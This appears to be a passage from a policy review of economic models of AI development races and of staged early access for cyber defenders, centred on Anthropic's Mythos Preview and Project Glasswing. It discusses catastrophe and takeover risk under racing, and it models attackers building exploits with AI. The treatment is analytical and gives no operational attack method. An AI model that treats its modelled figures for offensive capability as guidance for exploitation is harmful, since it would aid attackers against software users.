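The contest disappears if every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, because all the labs then work from the same frontier and none can get ahead. Each lab's research also brings the danger closer for the whole industry while speeding every lab's arrival, so each lab makes the trade-off that a common rule would set and slows to the coordinated pace without being ordered to. Gan notes that real releases fall short of this. Labs that delay publication have a head start during the delay, labs keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what the labs publish. Releasing a model's weights falls further short, since others get one finished model but not the research that will produce the next.

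None of these numbers is a forecast. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, then set the strength of the contest so that the model would reproduce that share. The 18 months is therefore an input, and only the 69 is a result of the model. With a contest half as strong, the racing labs take 29 months and the risk is 49 per cent. If the full-speed risk is below about 12 per cent, the model cannot reproduce the assumed share at any contest strength. The surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give median risks of 5 to 10 per cent, but they do not assume a full-speed takeoff, which should be more dangerous than the average case.

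The model also fixes safety effort at 5 per cent of computing power, and each lab chooses its research share once and cannot change it later. A lab that is ahead therefore cannot do more testing. When Gan imposes a safety share of 25 per cent on every lab, racing labs raise capability research from 50 to 75 per cent of their computing power, and the risk falls only to 54 per cent. They take that computing power from serving customers, but the model leaves out customers' payments and so understates the cost of racing. It estimates the harm from competing for a lead, but not what a developer would do with one.

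### The number of rivals

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that competition favours speed. In their model, firms divide resources between speed and safety as they work towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe. Beyond a critical market size, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda explains in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* (UChicago News) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it might as well try to win.

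Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers risk depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical size. According to UChicago News, more resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because each can then work on safety as well as capabilities. A limit on computing power could therefore increase risk in a concentrated market.

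The two models differ on whether rivals slow down when one firm does. In one, according to UChicago News, competitors should slow down too if a firm can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously. In Gan's model, rivals on a roughly equal footing slow down if the prize is large compared with what each lab keeps anyway, and speed up if it is small. When one of the three labs drops to the common-rule pace, the other two cut their research share from 50 to 35 per cent. The risk falls to 57 per cent, a drop about a quarter as large as under a common rule.

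Having fewer rivals is different from having a longer lead over them. Merging two labs removes a competitor, while a rule on exclusivity keeps the same competitors but changes what the winner gets.

### A leader that can stop and wait

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes two firms that can change their development speed at any moment and respond to each other. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a steady rate g, which is below the maximum development speed of 1. While the more capable firm's model is above the threshold, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can happen at any time. A firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at the lower rate β.

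If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety, each one's profit grows faster by (1-g)(α-β). When the effective disaster rate is below that figure, racing is worth the risk, and no equilibrium keeps both firms at the threshold permanently. A firm that slows down alone gives up more growth, (1-g)α, because its rival keeps racing. When the disaster rate is above (1-g)α, a firm does better to slow down even if its rival always races, so racing by both is no longer an equilibrium. Between the two figures, both racing and pacing are equilibria, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, this middle range runs from 0.5 to 1. If g rises to 0.9, the range falls to between 0.1 and 0.2, so faster safety progress makes pacing possible at much lower disaster rates.

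Under the pacing strategy, the firm that is behind always races. The firm ahead may also race for a while, but then it stops until safety or its rival catches up. In one worked example, the leader is at the safety threshold of 0.20 and its rival is at 0.10. The leader advances only as fast as safety does, the rival draws level, and both then keep to the threshold. But if the leader expects its rival to keep racing after catching up, it races at once, because that earns 0.3448 per unit of initial profit and slowing down earns 0.3396.

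In this model, the leader gives up its lead to improve safety. It can do so because only the more capable AI model is assumed to create danger, so a follower adds none while it catches up. That assumption suits risks that appear only at the frontier, but it fits poorly with AI models that criminals can already misuse, because a second careless seller adds to the harm. The leader also doesn't always pause. When safety is far behind, the wait would be so long, and expose the firm to so much danger, that the leader races indefinitely.

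Pacing also depends on each firm seeing what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh add a lag L during which a firm's new capability stays inside the company and its rival cannot observe it. A firm that secretly races during the lag gains a lead of L(1-g) before its rival can respond. Firms can sustain pacing at any lag if the danger is high enough, only at short lags if it is in the middle range, and not at all if it is low enough. With the example's profit values and a constant disaster rate, their formula implies that lowering that rate from 0.9 to 0.6 shortens the longest lag at which firms can sustain pacing by about six-sevenths.

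Developer-only use creates a lag of this kind. By this reasoning, a rule that kept models inside companies for longer could make racing more likely, even though it gave each company more time for testing. The problem is secrecy rather than exclusive use. A developer can keep a model to itself and still let outsiders check what it can do. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an evaluator working inside the company, such as the research organisation METR, could shorten the lag.

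### Ordering everyone to wait

If a government required all developers to wait between announcing an AI system and releasing it, the released systems would be worse, according to the model in Qi (2026), *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*. In this model, systems improve with development time, but firms gain by releasing first, so without a mandatory delay they release earlier than would be best for society. With the delay, firms race to announce instead, and a system's quality is fixed when it is announced.

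In an invented example, two firms would each release a model after ten months of work. A new rule requires three months between announcement and release, and whoever announces first sells first. The firms might then announce after eight months. The public would get a model with eight months of work in it, in month 11 instead of month 10.

The effect of a delay depends largely on whether developers stop working on an AI model once they announce it. The delay would be useful if they kept testing and repairing the model while they waited. They would also have less reason to hurry if announcing first did not secure first place in the market. Qi labels the paper preliminary and incomplete, and it has not been peer reviewed, so it is better evidence of a flaw to avoid when drafting a rule than of what delays generally do. In Qi's model, a minimum quality standard works better than a delay and can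 produce the best release date for society, because a firm gains no advantage by finishing early if it may not release the result.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that the advantage of moving first can cause premature deployment, especially when firms' technologies are similar. But they also find that a firm may wait, even without a rule requiring it, to learn from a rival's experience, and that too few firms may then enter.

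Penalising all risk-taking can also do harm. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race in which developers who skip precautions move faster but may lose everything in a setback. If skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the paper's conditions imply that private and public interests conflict when the chance of a setback is between 33 and 78 per cent. Below 33 per cent, society gains from the faster work and loses if a regulator punishes it. Because regulators seldom know the true chance early on, Han and colleagues propose letting developers choose whether to make a binding safety commitment and punishing only those who break one. In their model, a setback wipes out only the risk-taker's own gains, so the case for tolerating risk is much weaker where outsiders would be hurt.

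### The case for a large lead

A developer that is far enough ahead can spend months on safety and still finish first. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* uses how far ahead the biggest spenders can get as the basis for its "governance window", the time for designing safeguards before powerful models become common. It compares the best models with a "meek" model trained on a fixed budget of $1,000. Both benefit from cheaper hardware and better algorithms, but the frontier developer also increases its spending about 3.6-fold each year. Its advantage in predicting text grows at first and later shrinks, because each increase in computing power improves the predictions by less. By the paper's formula, the advantage peaks a little over three years after $1,000 was last enough to train a state-of-the-art model. With an older estimate of the returns to computing power, the peak comes at about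 ten years.

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* suggests that faster investment might improve safety, since a careful organisation that spent heavily would reach dangerous capabilities long before the public did. It also calls the window before the public catches up "a double-edged sword", because small groups could use it to accumulate power.

This argument concerns a lead over people with small budgets. Two large companies can both be years ahead of the $1,000 model but only two weeks apart. The governance window would then be long, but neither company could use it without risking falling behind, unless they agreed to slow down together. The paper also measures only average skill at predicting human text. According to the paper, newer training methods may change its findings, and small differences can be decisive where AI systems compete directly.

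### Why the models disagree

The argument that a large lead helps safety assumes that the leader's position is secure. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader is safe only to the extent that its lead protects it from a runner-up willing to cut corners. In Gan's model, all the labs start level, and the hope of getting ahead makes them hurry. The two results are compatible because this hope hurries developers only while the race is undecided. The effect on safety therefore depends on how much of the danger arises before one developer is clearly ahead. In Gan's baseline, three-quarters of the danger lies in the second half of the capability range, which labs cover in the last three months if they go at full speed.

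A leader also has to know that its lead is secure. A company that is seven months ahead but believes its rival is two months behind will plan for two months. The models seem to disagree about whether knowing more about rivals helps. It usually increases the risk in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but helps sustain restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's. The results differ because teams in the first model choose only once, so they can learn how close the race is but can't respond to what a rival does. Firms in the second keep adjusting, so they can detect a rival's sprint and match it, which makes sprinting less attractive. Frontier developers release models repeatedly and revise their plans as they go, so the second model seems closer to ordinary competition between them. The first would fit better if one more step might settle the race for good, because the loser would have no later chance to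 respond.

The models also treat safety knowledge differently. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms share a safety threshold that rises whatever they do, so a pause by the leader lets safety catch up for everyone without either firm having to do safety research. In Gan's model, each of three labs builds its own stock of safety knowledge, and a catastrophe at any lab ruins them all. Even if the leader used its time to make its own model completely safe, two rivals at full speed would still bring a 60 per cent chance of catastrophe on Gan's inputs. If the leader also gave them a year's worth of safety knowledge at the start, that chance would drop to about 28 per cent, provided they did not respond by racing faster.

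In Gan's model, racing labs speed up when safety research becomes more productive, which cancels roughly a quarter to a third of the improvement. This suggests that labs would also speed up if safety findings were shared, but a response of that size would leave most of the benefit of sharing. A leading lab may still hesitate to share findings that make an AI model more useful as well as safer, because publishing them would help its rivals catch up.

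## Models of early access for defenders: how long the window should be

An AI model that helps software companies fix flaws in their software can also help criminals find the same flaws and break in. This is why defenders are given access first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the balance between the two uses depends partly on choices about who gets access. Giving defenders an early access window is one such choice, and researchers use models to try to work out how long the window should be.

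An attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw, while a defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, check that it breaks nothing else, publish it and wait for users to install it. Researchers have long given software makers a head start by reporting flaws privately and publishing them only after a deadline, often 90 days. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Oracle's Gambit* that AI undermines this arrangement, because an attacker with a capable model can easily find the same flaw before it is published. The defender then needs a different advantage, such as a better AI model than the attacker has. The capability gap is the difference between what the two sides can do with the models available to them.

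Staged access can also be a way to gather information. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) recommends that a regulator choose between immediate release and a trial, then use any trial's results to decide whether to release or withdraw the model. The right length for the window would then depend on how quickly a trial reveals the risks, not on how quickly anyone can fix software.

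### How early access works with liability

Gans (2026), in *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, models a bank and an attacker who both search the bank's software for unknown flaws. The bank repairs the flaws it finds, while the attacker needs only one to cause a breach. Policymakers set how long the bank has early access and how liable it is for harm. Early access gives the bank time to remove flaws before an attack begins, and liability determines how hard the bank works during that time.

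Gans finds that making a bank liable for only part of the harm can be better than making it liable for all of it, even when the bank has early access. Full liability gives the bank every reason to prevent harm, but an attacker who expects the bank to repair its flaws soon will hurry, which cancels some of the benefit of the repairs. The extra spending on defence can then exceed the harm it prevents.

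Suppose a breach would do $100 million of harm and the bank can buy an extra search of its software for $5 million (both figures are invented). The chance of a breach depends on what both sides do.

| | Attacker does not hurry | Attacker hurries |
|---|---|---|
| No extra search | 20% | 25% |
| Extra search | 12% | 17% |

A bank that is liable for all the harm saves $8 million by searching, whatever the attacker does, so it spends the $5 million that the search costs. The attacker expects this and hurries, and the risk is 17 per cent. A bank that is liable for half the harm would save only $4 million, so it does not search. The attacker then has no reason to hurry, and the risk is 20 per cent. Full liability therefore prevents $3 million of expected harm but costs the bank $5 million.

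With an access window, the bank can do its extra search before the attacker has the AI model. Hurrying no longer helps the attacker, so the risk falls to 12 per cent, and the same $5 million prevents $8 million of harm. Full liability is now better than half liability. This matches Gans's finding that the best level of liability is "weakly higher" with a longer window, meaning that it rises or stays the same. If the bank's exposure starts low, a long enough window makes full liability the best choice.

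The drawback of the window is that everyone else has to wait. Suppose, in the example, that it delays public access by three months and so loses a twentieth of the value of that access. Withholding the model altogether would prevent the breach but lose all of that value. The table gives the net benefit of each policy in millions of dollars.

| Value of public access | Withhold the model | Window, then release; full liability | Immediate release; half liability |
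|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | -7.5 | -10 |
| 40 | 0 | 21 | 20 |
| 100 | 0 | 78 | 80 |

Gans finds that withholding a model is best when public access is worth little, giving defenders early access is best when public access is worth a moderate amount, and immediate release is best when it is worth a lot. He also finds that any of the three can be best when a planner chooses liability and timing together, and that a higher value of access can justify both a shorter window and weaker liability.

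These results apply when the bank's initial exposure is small enough, so they may not hold for an organisation with a large backlog of unrepaired flaws. They also show that a bank that bears little of the cost of a breach may leave much of a long window unused, so a window's length alone is a poor measure of how useful it is.

### Two pipelines of unequal length

Landolt and colleagues estimate how long the window should be using a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a decision first and the others respond. A lab with a new AI model chooses a window of W rounds. The defender gets the new model immediately, while the attacker uses the previous generation until the window closes. If W = 0, the release is public from the start. The lab can also choose an embargo, which keeps both sides on the old model throughout.

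The defender and the attacker then race on each flaw. In each round, a player tries one step on one flaw, and the quality of its AI model determines the chance of success. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. The attacker has to find the flaw and build an exploit (a working method of attack), which it can use in every later round. The exploit does less damage as more users install the patch. The attacker can also compare a shipped patch with the old software to see what changed, and build an exploit from that.

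The lab chooses the window with the largest payoff

U = u - c·ℓ,

where u is the defender's welfare, c is the cost to the lab of each round of delay, and ℓ is the number of rounds for which the lab keeps the new model from the attacker. For a window of W rounds, ℓ is W. Welfare is negative because it consists of the damage from attacks and the cost of the defender's own work. One unit is the damage from exploiting one flaw for one round while nobody has installed the patch.

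The contest runs for 48 rounds of seven days each. Landolt and colleagues assume that all users have a patch nine rounds after it ships. A step with a success chance of κ per round takes 1/κ rounds on average. With Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the model that Project Glasswing's partners received, the chance is 0.31 for finding a flaw and 0.26 for building an exploit, so an attacker needs an average of about 3.2 weeks to find the flaw and 3.8 weeks to build the exploit. The table gives the totals for one flaw, calculated from the paper's rates.

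| AI model that both sides use | Weeks until the attacker has an exploit | Weeks until the defender ships a patch |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39 | 35 |
| o4-mini | 23 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 13 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 | 10 |

Landolt and colleagues attribute the attacker's advantage to its shorter pipeline. By these averages, however, the attacker finishes before the defender ships a patch only with the three Claude models. With the two older models, the attacker is ahead only when also counting the time users take to install the patch. The attacker's advantage with Mythos Preview comes largely from an increase in the chance of building an exploit, from 0.14 to 0.26.

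When attacker and defender both move from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the defender's welfare barely changes, from -13.79 to -13.22, but the frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 to 0.34. Landolt and colleagues call this a Red Queen's race, in which both sides become more capable but the defender gains almost nothing. Nobody can check these modelled frequencies against real attacks, because AI's exact effect on attack frequency is unknown, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

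The result also depends on counting damage for only 48 weeks. With GPT-4o, a defender who works on two flaws one step at a time needs almost 70 weeks on average to ship both patches, so much of the damage would come after the count stops. With Mythos Preview, the defender needs about 20 weeks, so the count includes nearly all the damage. A longer count would probably make equal upgrades look better for the defender.

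*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) describes older theoretical work by Garfinkel and Dafoe, who found that when both sides invest more in finding flaws, the attacker tends to gain at first and the defender later, once investment is high. By then the defender has found nearly all the flaws, leaving few for an attacker to discover. That stage is hard to reach in Landolt and colleagues' model, because a better AI model does not make users install patches faster. Even if every step succeeded at the first attempt, an attacker would have an exploit after two weeks, while a patch would not reach all users until week 13.

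The case for a capability gap is stronger. If the defender has Mythos Preview and the attacker has only Opus 4.6, then on average the defender ships its patch about a week and a half before the attacker is ready, instead of three weeks after. With two flaws, the gap raises the defender's welfare from -13.22 to -9.47 and lowers the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.26. Public release and embargo both leave the two sides with equal models.

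### Where the 168 days come from

For the release of Mythos Preview, Landolt and colleagues calculate a best window of 24 rounds, or about 168 days, if there are two flaws to repair. Compared with public release, this window improves the defender's welfare by 3.48 and lowers the frequency of attacks to 0.27. With one flaw, the best window is 12 rounds, or 84 days.

The window doubles because the defender can try only one step a week, however many flaws it has. It needs about 10 weeks to ship one patch and 20 to ship two, and the best window is about a fifth longer in each case. Real software makers work on many flaws at once. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in its Firefox browser with Mythos Preview before the public release, according to Landolt and colleagues. At one patch every 10 weeks, a defender working alone would need more than 50 years to fix that many.

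If a defender can search for all its flaws at the same time, the number of flaws matters much less. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, study attacks on AI systems, such as malicious prompts, but their formula fits any fixed list of N flaws. They assume that each remaining flaw has at least a chance ε of discovery in every round, that the defender repairs it by the next round and that earlier repairs hold. The defender has then repaired everything, with a probability of at least 1-δ, after

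ln(N/δ)/ε

rounds, rounded up. With ε = 0.31, the weekly chance that Landolt and colleagues use for Mythos Preview, and δ = 0.05, that takes 10 weeks for one flaw, 12 for two and 28 for 271. These figures leave out the weeks that testing and installation would add, but they grow far more slowly than the number of flaws.

The formula holds only while the list of flaws is fixed. Majumdar and Chavan show that if new flaws keep appearing, a defender can eventually repair each one and still have some open at any given time. Most commercial software changes constantly, so an early-access window can reduce the backlog but may never clear it.

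#### The cost of delay

The 24 rounds also depend on assuming that each week of delay costs the lab 0.05 units, which would be $5 million if an unpatched flaw did $100 million of damage a week. Landolt and colleagues could not find this cost in public data, so they tried a range of values on an invented pair of AI models and chose one for which the best window was neither zero nor the maximum. That choice makes it less surprising that the best window for Mythos Preview also falls between the extremes.

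If delaying release costs the lab 0.05 a week, a 24-week window costs it 1.2 and improves the defender's welfare by 3.48. If the 3.75 improvement from the full capability gap assumes that the gap lasts all 48 weeks, the second 24 weeks add only 0.27 to welfare and cost another 1.2. At any cost above 0.145 a week, a 24-week window would be worse than immediate release. A shorter window could still be better than immediate release, and Landolt and colleagues find that some window beats both public release and embargo at every cost they examined for this model.

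The payoff also gives the defender's welfare full weight, as if the lab suffered the damage. A lab that bore only a tenth of the damage would compare a benefit of about 0.35 with a cost of 1.2 and reject the 24-week window. Landolt and colleagues acknowledge that a lab's choice may fall short of what is best for society. But 24 weeks could also be too long for society, even though the lab would accept it, if customers who cannot use the model lose a great deal, because c covers only the lab's own cost of waiting.

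#### The success rates

Landolt and colleagues estimated the weekly chances of success rather than measuring them. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 play five experts, among them a malware specialist and a compliance officer, and estimate the rates from published test results and developers' own reports. To allow for error, they redrew the rates 150 times for each release, using the disagreement between the five as the margin. In the case with one flaw, an early-access window was best in 95 per cent of the draws for Mythos Preview, and the middle 80 per cent of the draws gave windows of 9 to 15 weeks. But five roles played by one AI model can share the same mistake, in which case their disagreement understates the uncertainty.

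The panel judged that, for all five AI models, writing and testing a patch is easier than building an exploit. Direct tests were less favourable to defenders. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with *The Oracle's Gambit*, tested AI systems on attacking and repairing the same 209 publicly known flaws. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 201 attacks but only 178 repairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 in 167 attacks and 120 repairs. GPT-5.3-Codex did better at repair, with 175 repairs and 161 attacks, though the difference could be due to chance. In five further environments, where the solutions were not public, repair scored higher than attack in two and lower in three. Repair also scored higher in both of the cryptographic environments tested.

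Those results are success rates on single tasks, so they cannot replace the panel's weekly rates. But they suggest the defender's steps may take longer than the panel assumed. If the weekly chance of writing a patch with Mythos Preview were half the panel's figure, each patch would take about three more weeks, and the best window would probably be longer.

A patch can also fail after it has passed its tests. Heldt and colleagues examined 524 intervals in which a defender had stopped the original exploit, and in 92 of them another exploit still worked. Some of these intervals cover unfinished work, so the failure rate for finished patches may be lower. Landolt and colleagues assume in their model that every shipped patch works, so they overestimate how much defenders would accomplish during the window.

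#### Converting rounds into days

Landolt and colleagues call their conversion from rounds to calendar time approximate, and parts of it fit poorly with the evidence they cite. They report that turning a patch into an exploit now takes hours, but at their rate for Mythos Preview it takes more than three weeks. This rate has little effect on their results. But if the other steps are also much faster than one attempt a week, the window in days would depend mainly on how quickly users install patches. With one attempt a day, a defender would ship a patch after about 10 days, and users would still take nine weeks to install it.

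The nine-week window may be too short. It comes from an industry average of about 63 days to fix a flaw, which in the model is the time until every system has the patch. If systems are patched at an even rate, as they are in the model, an average of 63 days would mean that the last ones get the patch after 126 days. That would be a reason for a longer window, or for getting updates to users sooner. In the model, attackers would no longer gain from studying a patch if all users had it within about 16 days.

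The best window in the early-access model is hard to compare with the window Anthropic gave its partners. Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of the same underlying AI model, on 9 June 2026, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*. That was 63 days, or nine rounds, after it announced Project Glasswing, though partners had started using the AI model before the announcement. Fable 5 had safeguards that restricted its riskiest functions, including those for cybersecurity. If the safeguards worked, the capability gap lasted longer than the window, and 63 days of exclusive access gave more protection than 63 days would in the early-access model.

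### What the two models imply about length

Gans and Landolt et al. agree that some period of early access can be better than either immediate release or withholding, and that it should be shorter when delay costs more. Neither gives much support to the idea that more powerful AI models need longer windows. Gans finds that when searching becomes more productive for both sides, staged access is the best policy in more circumstances, but the window need not lengthen. In Landolt et al.'s results for a single flaw, the window mostly gets shorter.

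| New AI model | Median best window, in weeks | Middle four-fifths of draws | Draws in which a window was best |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 25 | 8 to 36 | 87% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19 | 9 to 25 | 85% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 | 2 to 15 | 80% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 9 to 15 | 95% |

A better AI model lets the defender finish sooner, so the defender needs a shorter window. The best window is almost the same length for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, but it prevents more harm for Mythos Preview. A model's danger therefore matters more in deciding whether to have a window than in deciding how long it should be.

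The two models make different assumptions about how the defender uses the time. In Landolt and colleagues' model, the defender always does its best, so longer access automatically produces more patches. In Gans's model, the bank needs an incentive to work, and liability provides it. A planner who applied the first model's 24-week window to companies that bear little of the cost of a breach would probably get less protection than that model predicts.

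Attackers also behave differently in the two models. Gans's attacker cannot begin until the window closes, but may then hurry. Landolt and colleagues' attacker works throughout with the older AI model and can't speed up by trying harder. This second assumption is closer to a world in which criminals already have capable public models, but it leaves out the possibility, which Gans includes, that attackers speed up. If attackers expected a wave of patches and used their older tools more intensively during the window, some of the window's benefit would disappear.

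Landolt and colleagues also assume a single defender who has the new AI model from the start. But Project Glasswing gave access to a limited group, and Mosk notes that independent bug bounty researchers were not included. A company outside the group gets the model on the same day as attackers, so it has no head start in fixing its own software. It benefits only when companies in the group fix products it also uses. A longer window allows more of those fixes but gives the company no more time for its own, which is a reason to admit more defenders before extending the window.

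The calculation for Mythos Preview also assumes that the attacker can't get a comparable model elsewhere before the window closes. Landolt and colleagues leave competition between labs to future work. If a rival published an equally capable open-weight model 12 weeks into a 24-week window, attackers could use that model for the remaining 12 weeks, while the first lab's ordinary customers would still lack access to its model.

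## A natural experiment: early access to Claude Mythos Preview

Calculations of the best access window depend on assumptions about how fast defenders find and repair flaws with a better AI model. Project Glasswing provides some evidence of how defenders use such a model in practice.

### Who got the model, and on what terms

Anthropic announced the project on 7 April 2026 with eleven other launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), many of them had already been using the model for several weeks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access, but Anthropic did not name them.

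Partners were to use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software and in open-source software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. After the preview period, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (words or parts of words) sent to the model and $125 per million received. Anthropic set no closing date and did not plan to sell Mythos Preview to the public. It first wanted safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous uses of such models.

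On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in fields such as power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of these organisations could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic also expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within six to 12 months, which would end its lead between December 2026 and June 2027.

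Companies in China and Russia could not join. Anthropic does not offer its services in either country, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to companies elsewhere that Chinese owners control, as Mosk explains. Independent researchers who look for flaws in other companies' products had no access either. Both groups could use only much weaker AI models. On ExploitBench, which tests how well models build working attacks, Mythos Preview scored 57.2, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 and GLM-5.2, one of the best Chinese models, scored 21.4.

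Anthropic has since replaced Mythos Preview several times. Mythos 5, which Anthropic suspended for a time, followed in June. On 6 October Anthropic opened a verification programme with three levels of access. Any security team can apply, and Anthropic said that Glasswing members would move into the programme. By November the newest version was Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists prices starting at about a third of Mythos Preview's. More than seven months after Mythos Preview's launch, only vetted organisations could buy the least restricted version, while the public got Fable 5.2, the version with added safeguards.

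### Comparing firms with and without access

If Microsoft published more flaws in May than in February, Mythos Preview might be the reason, but so might a busy season or another AI tool. Mosk therefore compares the change at firms with access to the change at firms without it. In an invented example, a firm with access goes from 30 published flaws a month to 75, while a firm without access goes from 5 to 6. If the first firm's count would also have grown by a fifth without access, it would have reached 36, so access slightly more than doubled it. This method, which economists call difference-in-differences, assumes that both firms' counts would have grown at the same rate if neither had access.

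Mosk collected 177,104 flaws published between January 2024 and October 2026. Nearly all come from the CVE List, an international register that gives each published flaw a number and a date. The firms with access in his study are the twelve launch partners and IBM, which joined in May. He compares these 13 Glasswing firms with 267 Chinese firms over the six months before and the six months after the launch. The Chinese firms make many similar products, such as phones, routers and operating systems, and none could get the model at any point. Other Western companies are a less reliable comparison because some may have joined in June.

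Before the launch, each Glasswing firm published an average of 29 flaws a month. After it, that number rose by about 120 per cent relative to the Chinese firms, or about 36 more flaws a month per firm. The table shows the result under each method, with Mosk's logarithmic estimates converted into percentages.

| Comparison | Months covered | Change with access |
|---|---|---|
| 267 Chinese firms (main estimate) | Oct 2025 to Sep 2026 | +120% |
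| Same firms, more weight on those that publish many flaws | Oct 2025 to Sep 2026 | +211% |
| Same firms, allowing Glasswing firms their own growth trend | Jan 2024 to Sep 2026 | +99% |
| Same firms, allowing for the release of Claude Opus 4.6 | Oct 2025 to Sep 2026 | +63% |
| 27 Chinese technology firms that Mosk identifies by name | Oct 2025 to Sep 2026 | about +90% |
| 26 large non-Chinese firms | Oct 2025 to May 2026 | +40% |
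| Pretended launch in April 2025, Chinese firms | Oct 2024 to Sep 2025 | -3% |

The pretended launch, a check on the method, correctly shows no effect, since nothing happened in April 2025. The result also does not depend on one unusual company. When Mosk left out each Glasswing firm in turn, the estimate stayed between 100 and 139 per cent.

The 40 per cent in the comparison with Western firms looks much smaller, but it covers only the first two months after the launch, when the gap with Chinese firms was also small. It is probably also too low, because the difference between the groups understates the model's effect if firms in the comparison group had the model too. One of the 26 firms in that group is Cloudflare, an internet services company, and Anthropic's update of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), describes what Cloudflare had already found with Mythos Preview. Other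 firms in the group may have been on Anthropic's unnamed list.

Some of the gap between the groups may come from Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released to the public in February 2026 and which Chinese firms could not use either. Allowing for it cuts the estimated effect of Mythos Preview to 63 per cent. That correction probably goes too far, because it attributes to Opus 4.6 the flaws that partners published in March, when they were already using Mythos Preview. But Western firms also had GPT-5.5 from April, and the Chinese firms did not. The main estimate is best read as the effect of having the strongest American models, of which Mythos Preview was the most capable at finding and exploiting flaws.

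Chinese law could also distort the comparison. Since 2021 it has required software makers to report flaws to a ministry within two days and has forbidden researchers to publish details before a fix exists. A constant effect would not matter, but a crackdown after April would have lowered the Chinese numbers and made the Glasswing firms look better. Mosk found no sign of one. Flaws recorded for Chinese firms rose from 157 to 193 a month, and the share that independent organisations published without needing the maker's cooperation barely changed, from 63 to 61 per cent. He cannot rule out that the authorities held back flaws that never reached any public database.

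Anthropic chose its partners because much of the world depends on their software. Such companies also have large security teams that can act on what the model finds. A small manufacturer with two programmers might get much less from the same access, so it would be a mistake to multiply Mosk's estimate by the number of companies that could be admitted.

### What the extra flaws were

The rise was largest among high-impact flaws, those that could do more damage than the typical published flaw. This matters because reporting thousands of trivial faults would raise the count without making anybody safer. High-impact flaws increased by about 150 per cent, or about 23 a month for each firm, from a baseline of 14 a month. The number of flaws that attackers can exploit remotely without a password roughly doubled.

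AI models are especially good at finding errors in how a program uses memory, because these errors often crash the program, which confirms they are real. The number of these errors found roughly doubled, but so did the number of flaws found that no automatic test can confirm, such as a missing check on who may open a file. The model's usefulness was therefore not limited to the easiest targets.

The newly published flaws do not look like a backlog of old reports that firms cleared before attackers got better tools. A backlog would have included many flaws that had waited a long time. Mosk measured the time between a firm reserving a number for a flaw in the register and publishing the flaw. The median fell from 75 days to 22, and the number of flaws that had waited more than three months did not change relative to Chinese firms. These are not full repair times, because a firm may reserve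 the number only when its repair is ready.

The credits for finding flaws give more direct evidence. Flaws that firms credited to their own staff rose from about 4 a month per firm to 32, which accounts for about a third of the total rise. Another quarter came from individuals with no stated employer, most of whom presumably had no access to Mythos Preview. Newcomers using public AI models may have found many of these flaws, but Mosk's main estimate includes them. Some of the remaining flaws have no named finder, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from the partners' own use of the model.

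### Whether repair kept up

Mosk found no slowdown in repair. He used reports from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes outside researchers' findings to software makers and records when each maker publishes a fix. Before the launch, Glasswing firms typically took about 110 days to publish a fix. Afterwards they became somewhat faster relative to other makers, though this could be chance. Mosk can rule out a slowdown of more than about 13 per cent. Distributors of the Linux operating system also passed on Glasswing firms' fixes as quickly as before, in a median of one day.

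These measures count only flaws that have become public, usually with a fix, so they leave out the backlog of unfixed ones. Anthropic's May update gives a sense of how large that backlog can get. Separately from its partners' work, Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The table shows how far the flaws rated high or critical had progressed toward a fix by 22 May, 45 days after the launch.

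| Stage | Number of severe flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and severe | 1,094 |
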